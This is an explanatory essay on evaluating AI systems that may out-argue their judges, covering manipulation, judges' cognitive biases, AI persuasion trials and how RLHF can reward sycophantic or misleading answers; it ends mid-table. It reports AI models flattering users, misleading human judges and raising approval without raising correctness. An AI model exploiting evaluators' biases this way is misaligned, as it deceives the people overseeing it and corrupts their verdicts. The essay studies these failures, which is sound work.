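# Evaluating AI systems that can out-argue their judges and exploit cognitive biases

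## What changes when an AI system may know more than its judge?

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and customers run them before they trust one with real work. Each evaluation ends in a verdict, such as that an answer is right or that advice is safe. For a long time, human experts could give that verdict fairly easily because they knew more than the system. On a growing number of tasks they no longer do, and a system that knows more than its judge, or argues better, can get a good verdict for a bad answer.

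Evaluations are most reliable when the evaluator can compare a system's answers with ground truth, which is the correct answer established without relying on the system or its judge. Huyen (2025), in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of fraud detection. Analysts label a set of transactions as fraudulent or honest, the model labels the same transactions, and the evaluator counts the matches. Code is even easier to check because the evaluator can run it. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers should return 5 for 15 and 20, and any other result is wrong however well the model defends it.

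Many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have too many acceptable responses to list in an answer key, so a judge, either a person or a model, has to evaluate each response. Companies often use a second AI model as the judge because it can read a book in seconds, while a person needs hours. But AI judges have different weaknesses from human ones. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers of about 100 words that contained factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words.

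How reliable a judge's opinion is depends on what the judge knows or can find out. Most adults can mark a first-grader's sums because they know the answers. A judge who doesn't know the answer may still be able to check it, as someone grading a summary of a novel can by reading the novel. Sometimes the judge can do neither, which Huyen compares to a student grading the teacher. Few people, for example, can tell whether a solution to a PhD-level maths problem is correct, even after an afternoon of looking things up.

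Whether a judge can check an answer depends on how much time the judge has. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes per question to judge answers about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answer key came from other readers who had no time limit, so the answers could be checked given enough time, but three minutes was hardly enough.

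A judge who doesn't know the right answer and can't check it can still consider how confident the system's answer sounds, how coherent it is, and how often the system was right before. Most of these can improve without the answers becoming more accurate. This matters more because judges' opinions also shape the systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a recipe in which developers first train a language model to follow requests, then train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, and finally adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the second model.

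Researchers have been looking for ways to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system, which they call scalable oversight. For example, they might give the judge more computing power or have two capable systems debate each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using these methods in production.

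### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

A judge who listens to a system's case is open to persuasion, and some persuasion is exactly what a judge ought to respond to. So it helps to have words for the different kinds. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, whose tests found that a current model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, use these definitions:

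- Persuasion is any form of influence that aims to change a person's belief or behaviour.
- Rational persuasion is persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Its goals are open, the person has room to think, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives that thinking.
- Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately gets around the person's capacity to reason, or weakens it, by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information.
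- Deception is a special case of manipulation, in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief.

Suppose an AI system tries to get an engineer to approve a bridge design. Presenting the load calculations is rational persuasion, and inventing a test result is deception. Dwelling on how angry the engineer's colleagues will be about another delay is manipulation, even if they really will be angry. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, which takes options away by force, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

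The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a machine. A training process can reward misleading arguments without anyone intending it to, and whether a language model intends anything is an open question. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, avoids the problem. It classes an output as manipulative if the output is likely to change someone's mind by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. An evaluator can apply that test to a transcript without knowing what happened inside the model.

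Persuasion in real conversations is rarely purely rational or purely manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same pitch. An AI system could likewise mix evidence and manipulation to persuade a judge, and an evaluator would then have to decide how much of the effect came from each.

Judges can reach right verdicts through manipulation and wrong ones through rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in the process of manipulation, which is always present because it subverts the person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which may not follow. If a system manipulates a judge into accepting a correct answer, the score won't reveal the manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who hears sound reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal but has no way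 of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients, and the child gets ill. Likewise, a judge who could spot every manipulative trick would still accept some wrong answers because of gaps in their knowledge.

### The biases a judge brings along

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable error in how people form judgements. Such errors can arise from heuristics, the shortcuts people use because working everything out would take too long. One familiar bias is to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Losing a £20 note, for example, upsets most people more than finding one pleases them. Because a bias pushes judges' verdicts in the same direction, its effects don't cancel out over many verdicts as random mistakes tend to. Its predictability also means that a system can come to produce whatever triggers it.

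Automation bias, one of the two biases that matter most when people judge machines, is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to neglect contrary evidence. An everyday example is a driver who trusts the satnav over what they can see through the windscreen. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 news reports of navigation disasters. One tourist drove across a beach into the Atlantic, although the ocean was visible, and a person in Belgium set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia after passing road signs in several languages. They warn against blaming the drivers alone, since missing map data played a part in about a quarter of the incidents.

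Expertise only partly protects judges from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The figures for inexperienced radiologists were 79.7% and 19.8%. The product was simulated, so these figures can't be read as error rates in real clinics. Still, wrong suggestions often misled radiologists who could check them against the mammogram in front of them.

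Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) quotes Francis Bacon's 1620 remark that people who believe in dreams and omens notice when they come true but overlook the far more common failures.

Nickerson reviews evidence that this also happens to people with nothing at stake. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, the experimenter shows people the numbers 2-4-6 and asks them to find the rule behind them. They propose other triplets, and the experimenter tells them whether each one fits. People typically guess a rule like "successive even numbers" and test it with triplets that follow it, such as 8-10-12 or 20-22-24. They hear "yes" every time and become more confident. If the real rule is any three increasing numbers, they won't discover their mistake unless they try a triplet that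 their guess rules out, such as 3-5-7. A neutral judge can make the same mistake by looking only for evidence that would support a system's answer.

The two biases can also reinforce each other. A judge who assumes that the machine is probably right then interprets everything they look up in light of that assumption. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, together with answers from an older version of GPT-4. The participants knew that the answers were usually but not always correct. After about twenty minutes of online research per question, they were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, including when it was wrong.

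### How approval can rise while the answers stay the same

In a hypothetical evaluation, a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers (72) and 30% of the wrong ones (6). That 30% is the judge's false acceptance rate. Of the 78 accepted answers, 92% are right, so the judge improves on the 80% that would be right without one.

Now suppose the system gets better only at rhetoric. It still gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the judge still accepts 72 of the right ones. But the false acceptance rate rises to 80%, so the judge accepts 16 wrong answers instead of 6. The judge now accepts 88 answers, of which only 82% are right. Approval has risen by ten points although the answers are no better, and anyone who relies on the accepted answers is worse off.

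The general formula is short. Let *p* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. Then

approval = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*

share of accepted answers that are right = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A higher *f* raises approval but makes the accepted answers less reliable. A higher *p* raises both approval and reliability, provided the judge accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones. An evaluator who sees only the approval figure can't tell which one has risen. To get 88 answers out of 100 accepted by the original judge by being right more often, the system would have needed about 97 right answers. A score of 88 could therefore come from a system that is now almost always right, or from one that makes as many mistakes as before but faces a judge with a higher *f*. If *f* rose to 90%, level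 with *a*, 80% of the accepted answers would be right, the same share as with no judge.

Wen and colleagues measured this pattern in small language models, where RLHF raised human approval while correctness barely moved.

### The judge who will not be moved

Judges who distrust anything that sounds too convincing will also evaluate systems badly, because a system that contradicts its judge may be correct, and often will be when it knows more than the judge. If a radiologist dismisses every AI finding that conflicts with their first impression, the AI can never show them the tumour they missed. An evaluation with such a judge measures how far the system agrees with the judge rather than how good it is.

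Suppose a stubborn judge sees the same 100 answers and accepts only half of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts 41 answers, of which 40 (98%) are right. That is the highest share of any judge so far, but the judge also rejects 40 right answers. If we count both right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected as correct verdicts, the original judge gets 86 out of 100, the judge who fell for the rhetoric gets 76, and the stubborn judge gets 59.

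This kind of stubbornness is plausible. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would have accepted from a human. Trying to make judges more careful can also make them more resistant to correct answers. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their participants a list of research questions to help them test the model's answer. These participants moved towards wrong answers as far as the others did, but moved less far towards correct ones.

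A judge can fail by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones, and a single figure, whether the approval rate or the share of accepted answers that are right, can hide either failure. An evaluator needs to know how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Calculating these rates requires ground truth, but people turn to judges mostly where there is none. Researchers usually get around this by testing judges on questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't, as Wen's and Recchia's groups both did. Researchers must then assume that a judge who does well on those questions would also do well on questions that nobody can yet answer, which no experiment of this kind can test directly.

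## How well do current AI systems change people's minds?

How persuasive AI systems already are partly determines how far better rhetoric can raise a judge's false acceptance rate. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which people rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it with an AI system, and then rate it again. These trials show how far a conversation with an AI system can move someone's opinion, and whether a skilled person could have moved it as far. However, the participants aren't judging an evaluation, and most of the statements have no ground truth.

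### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with very strong human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in all. They preregistered each experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data so that readers can see whether they changed the analysis afterwards.

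In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system, without being told which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the stance again. The AI persuaders, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told to persuade by providing information.

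People's ratings can change between the first and second time they are asked for reasons unrelated to the arguments. They may think again, click carelessly, or be in a better mood after a pleasant chat. The researchers therefore gave another group an active control, a conversation with GPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The procedure was otherwise the same for both groups. If people who started with similar views average 60 after a persuasive conversation and 50 after the control conversation, the persuasive effect is 10 points.

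The human persuaders came from four groups. Two were a random sample of online workers and the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third group was elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy stances and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The fourth group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best persuader in each group except the random sample won £1,000.

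| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's own effect was about 13 points. Of the people who initially disagreed with the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

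Group averages could hide a few people who are as persuasive as AI, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four points below AI's. Their method pulls each estimate towards the group average because each person had too few conversations for a precise estimate. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16.

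In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or the control chatbot. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

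These results come from typed conversations between strangers, which is also how most people encounter chatbots. Writing suits a language model better than it suits a canvasser, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Humans might do better face to face, or with people who already know and trust them.

### Older models, and what makes a model persuasive

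A lead this large is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants in total and models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference that could easily be due to chance. However, results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so the average may combine settings in which AI did better with others in which it did worse. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

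*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg et al., 2026) found a similar balance in formal debates. The researchers entered Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model, in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each debate. Llama won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21. The raters generally scored it higher than the humans on qualities such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence and convincingness.

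Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, looked for what makes some models more persuasive than others. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in about 91,000 persuasive conversations with people in the UK. Conversation itself made a large difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of the gap between the older studies and the newer ones may therefore come from the switch to conversations. The researchers also measured how much several other changes added:

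| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the old one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a finished model behaves. OpenAI doesn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive.

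For the third row, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 past conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive system therefore doesn't need the largest model.

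Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests also details such as age and party. No form of personalisation increased the persuasive effect by more than one point.

The instruction to use facts was the most effective of eight randomly assigned strategies, which included storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible, so the 2026 experiments used the facts instruction.

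### Coaching for the humans and a speed limit for the AI

If AI wins because it uses better techniques, people might be able to learn them. For their second experiment in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the elite debaters back, and 43 came. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their earlier conversations and see how far each one had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point.

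After eight hours with the tool, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and contained more factual claims. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). AI still led them by 4.1 points. Before coaching, the comparable lead was 6.0 points. This is higher than the 4.6 in the table above because it uses only the AI results from the first experiment.

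The researchers also tested the AI with its replies limited to roughly human length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. So some participants in the second experiment talked to an AI that wrote about 55 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before sending it. This removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

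The researchers assigned participants at random to the limited or the unlimited version, so this is better evidence about causes than a comparison between different models. Participants also exchanged about as many messages with the slower AI as with the fast one, so they didn't lose interest in it. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Shorter messages leave out arguments, and a longer wait gives the reader time to think of objections.

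### Does the number of claims explain AI's lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information matters most. Their explanation, which they call claim density, is that AI persuades better because it fits more checkable factual claims into a conversation. "The policy would cost £2 billion a year" is a checkable claim, unlike "the policy is unfair". The unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12.

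The participants' ratings of their conversation partners fit this account. The limited AI scored about 12 points lower than the unlimited one on the strength of its arguments and on how much people felt they had learned. Its scores for understanding the person and for being enjoyable to talk to were only 6 or 7 points lower.

The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Opinions shifted more in groups with more claims per conversation, and a linear fit on the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in these shifts (R² = 0.89). When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell to 0.75. After adjusting for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

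These strong correlations don't prove that the claims did the persuading. An R² of 0.89 across 13 group averages is little evidence of why any one person changed their mind. More importantly, nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The AI groups with more claims also had more words and, for the limited AI, different waiting times. When the researchers analyzed claims and words together, claims had the stronger link with persuasion, but that is still only a correlation.

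In the researchers' figures, coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that the debaters went from about three claims to between four and five. The limited AI made about 12 claims, more than twice as many, but was no more persuasive than the debaters. Something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give another reason for doubt. They tested the 2025 study's facts instruction on newer models, with the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants as topics, and measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. On average across the models, the instruction made no clear difference. It cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11, and GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive in an earlier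 round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 gained about three points each, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

Chen, Kalla and Le also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not correlated with how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, had the strongest correlation. But a chatbot may well suggest a petition because the person already agrees, so this correlation doesn't establish the cause either. The rating for sources and numbers also differs from a count of claims, because a chatbot can make many claims without citing anything.

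More information probably makes many models more persuasive, but not all of them. Even where it does, Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why. Each claim might add a little to the effect, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for a judge, because changing your mind in response to a relevant fact is reasonable, while counting arguments without weighing them is a shortcut that a system with a weak case could exploit.

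### False claims went largely unnoticed

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check more than 466,000 claims made by the AI models, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

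These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, suggests that the inaccuracies arise because a model pressed to supply more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. The researchers also told one Llama model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

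False claims are a problem for an evaluation even if they are only about as persuasive as true ones, as they seemed to be in the 2026 experiments. After each conversation, participants rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims, so people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more suspicious. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

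The participants were not trying to catch errors, and they might have caught more if asked to. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a judge's sense that something is off.

### How long do the effects last?

Much of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three of the 2026 experiments rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants who received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later showed no sign of a remaining effect from either AI or the canvassers.

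The follow-up was not preregistered, but it found a difference that was still there months later. That would be hard to explain if participants had moved their ratings just to be polite or to give the researchers what they seemed to want. The active control can't rule out those motives because nobody in that group heard an argument about the policy. AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%, whereas one might expect AI's effect to fade faster if its long, rapid messages had simply overwhelmed people.

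### Would AI be as persuasive outside a paid study?

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts that AI systems are persuasive in experiments but doubts that this will give them much influence. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind during a conversation. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid, whereas a voter can delete a text message from a campaign's chatbot.

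Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, noting that few people outside a survey would spend 14 minutes on a text conversation about policy, and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. AISI also calls the real-world effects uncertain and reports little evidence that anyone is using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

One way to test Simon's argument is to include what campaigns pay to get people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) does this by separating whether a person receives a message from whether they accept it. Simon reports the paper's estimate that a chatbot costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. By this estimate, the need for attention makes AI persuasion far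 more expensive than the price of running a chatbot suggests, but it is still cheaper than what campaigns do now.

Newer chatbots may be more persuasive than human campaign messages. The 2025 experiments found the two about equally persuasive, but when Chen, Kalla and Le repeated the comparison with newer models, the chatbots did better. On tuition for immigrants, they increased support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The comparison wasn't entirely even, since the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chatbot conversation ran to seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

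Simon's argument is also weaker where people seek out the AI themselves, because they have already given it their attention. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some of them ask about politics. No trial has yet measured whether many small shifts in such conversations would add up or fade away.

So Simon is right that nobody can predict an election from a 13-point shift in a paid study. Inattention limits campaigns that have to find an audience, but it offers much less protection to people who have already decided to listen.

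### What about a judge who has to be accurate?

Judges in an evaluation have to read the system's case, so getting their attention is not a problem as it is in an election. A paid study therefore resembles an evaluation more closely than it resembles an election. The persuasive effect fades to 1.9 points months later, but judges usually give their verdict straight after reading, so the immediate shift of about 13 points is the relevant one.

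Other differences make it hard to draw conclusions about judges. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 53 hasn't made a mistake, because political opinions have no correct answer. The trials therefore can't show how many wrong answers a judge would accept. The participants also had no reason to try to be right, since they were paid about £12 an hour whatever they ended up believing. A judge whose pay depends on accuracy might look things up, ask harder questions or trust the system less. The AI systems also argued for one side because the researchers had told them to. A system instructed to answer truthfully may never try to persuade the judge.

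The trials do show that being persuaded is poor evidence that the persuader is right. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased support for the policies by 26 percentage points among people who had opposed them, and reduced it by 12 points among people who had supported them. Since the same system could move people in either direction on the same question, a judge who hears only one side should expect to find it convincing whether or not it is correct.

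Judges who want to be accurate may also lack the time to check. The AI made 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds. If a judge needed two minutes to check each claim, checking them all would take more than an hour. A careful judge would have to check a few and guess about the rest, and the 2026 results suggest that people are barely better than chance at guessing which conversations contain false claims.

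An evaluator could limit how much a system may write, since a similar limit removed AI's lead over the debaters. But that experiment measured only how much people changed their minds. A shorter answer might leave out misleading claims, but it might also leave out evidence for true ones, so the judge might accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Researchers would have to test the limit on questions with known answers to find out whether it helps.

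## How does training on approval teach a system to exploit bias?

Researchers told the AI systems in the persuasion trials to argue for one side. Training can teach an ordinary chatbot to win people over with bad arguments even though no developer tells it to. If people sometimes rate an answer highly because it is long, sounds confident or agrees with them, RLHF makes answers with those traits more common.

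### Where raters' biases enter the training

Suppose a user writes, "I've got a cold, so I'm taking some leftover antibiotics." In response A, the model explains in two sentences that antibiotics don't work on colds because viruses cause them. In response B, it congratulates the user on acting early, lists the benefits of antibiotics over four paragraphs and cites a study that doesn't exist. Each step of RLHF can favour B:

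1. Developers fine-tune the model on example answers, which people or other models have written. The model picks up their style, so if the examples are long and agreeable, its answers will be too.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A rater who knows little about colds may take B's length for thoroughness, its confidence for knowledge and its citation for evidence. A rater who also takes antibiotics for colds may simply enjoy the agreement.
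3. Developers train a preference model to predict these choices. It learns that B won but not why, so it may give high scores to long, confident, agreeable answers with citations on any subject.
4. The language model writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A feature that tipped only some of the raters' choices can now influence every answer.

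If the developer then asks similar raters to evaluate the new model, they will probably like it more, partly because they make the same mistakes as the raters in step 2. Some developers skip step 3 and train directly on the raters' choices, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), but those choices contain the same biases.

### A toy model of selection

A small calculation shows how selecting for approval also selects for bias. Let each answer have a quality *Q* and a bias appeal *B*, which stands for everything that raters like about the answer for bad reasons. Approval is the sum of the two:

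*S* = *Q* + *B*

We assume that *Q* and *B* are independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve) with an average of 0. The system writes 16 candidate answers, and we keep the one with the highest *S*.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If *Q* and *B* both have a standard deviation of 1, *S* has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The winner's approval is therefore about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above average. *Q* and *B* contribute equally to the variation in *S*, so in the winner each is above average by half that amount, or about 1.25.

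If *B* has a standard deviation of 2 instead, it accounts for four fifths of the variance in *S* (4 out of 5). Approval then rises by about 3.95, of which 0.79 is quality and 3.16 is bias appeal. In general, writing σ for a standard deviation,

gain in *Q* = 1.77 × σ<sub>Q</sub>² / √(σ<sub>Q</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)

gain in *B* = 1.77 × σ<sub>B</sub>² / √(σ<sub>Q</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)

| Standard deviation of *B* (that of *Q* is 1) | Gain in quality | Gain in bias appeal |
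|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 3.16 |

A small bias does little damage, but when the bias is large, selection raises bias appeal more than quality. Adding candidates doesn't change the ratio between the two gains. With 1,000 candidates and a standard deviation of 2 for *B*, quality would rise by about 1.45 and bias appeal by about 5.80.

The same formula applies when a judge has trouble seeing quality. If the judge registers only half of each difference in quality, so that *S* = *Q*/2 + *B*, and *Q* and *B* each have a standard deviation of 1, quality again rises by only 0.79. Harder questions therefore weaken selection for quality even if the judge is no more biased than before.

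In this model, selection always improves quality at least a little. That result depends on *Q* and *B* being independent, which is doubtful for agreement with the user. When a user is wrong, an answer can't be both accurate and in full agreement with them, so accuracy and agreement are negatively correlated. With a standard deviation of 2 for *B* and a correlation of −0.6, picking the best of 16 lowers quality by about 0.22 while raising approval by about 2.85.

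The model also assumes that raters share the same bias. If one rater liked long answers and another liked short ones, their preferences would partly cancel out. The model keeps one winner out of 16, while real training gradually shifts the odds of many kinds of answer. The figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what will happen to any particular chatbot.

### Do raters really reward agreement?

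Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in the data that developers train on. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful response. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and then used these features to predict which response people had chosen.

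Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But raters also favoured truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a similarly modest preference for agreement in the same dataset. The winning response agreed with the user more than the losing one did in 35.5% of pairs, and less in 24.9%. In a newer dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was also for agreeing with claims that were correct. Still, a model trained on such data might learn to agree with users even when they are wrong.

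Sharma's group also tested very well-written sycophantic answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions, had a model write up to 4,096 replies supporting each one, and kept the highest-scoring reply. The preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

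Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer corrections that came with explanations, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because the raters weren't the users whose beliefs the replies supported. They probably couldn't tell which of two convincing explanations was true.

Optimizing for the preference model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to what users wanted to hear. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

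All five assistants that the group tested in 2023, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic. The researchers asked factual questions and then objected to the answers, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27%.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers harder to catch?

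The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on human judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They had 35 people with reading experience judge answers, and 10 students with Python experience judge programs, that the models produced before and after RLHF. Judges had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

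For the passages, the researchers tried two preference models, one trained on human verdicts about similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the system for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the judges, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study.

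| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | False acceptance rate, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

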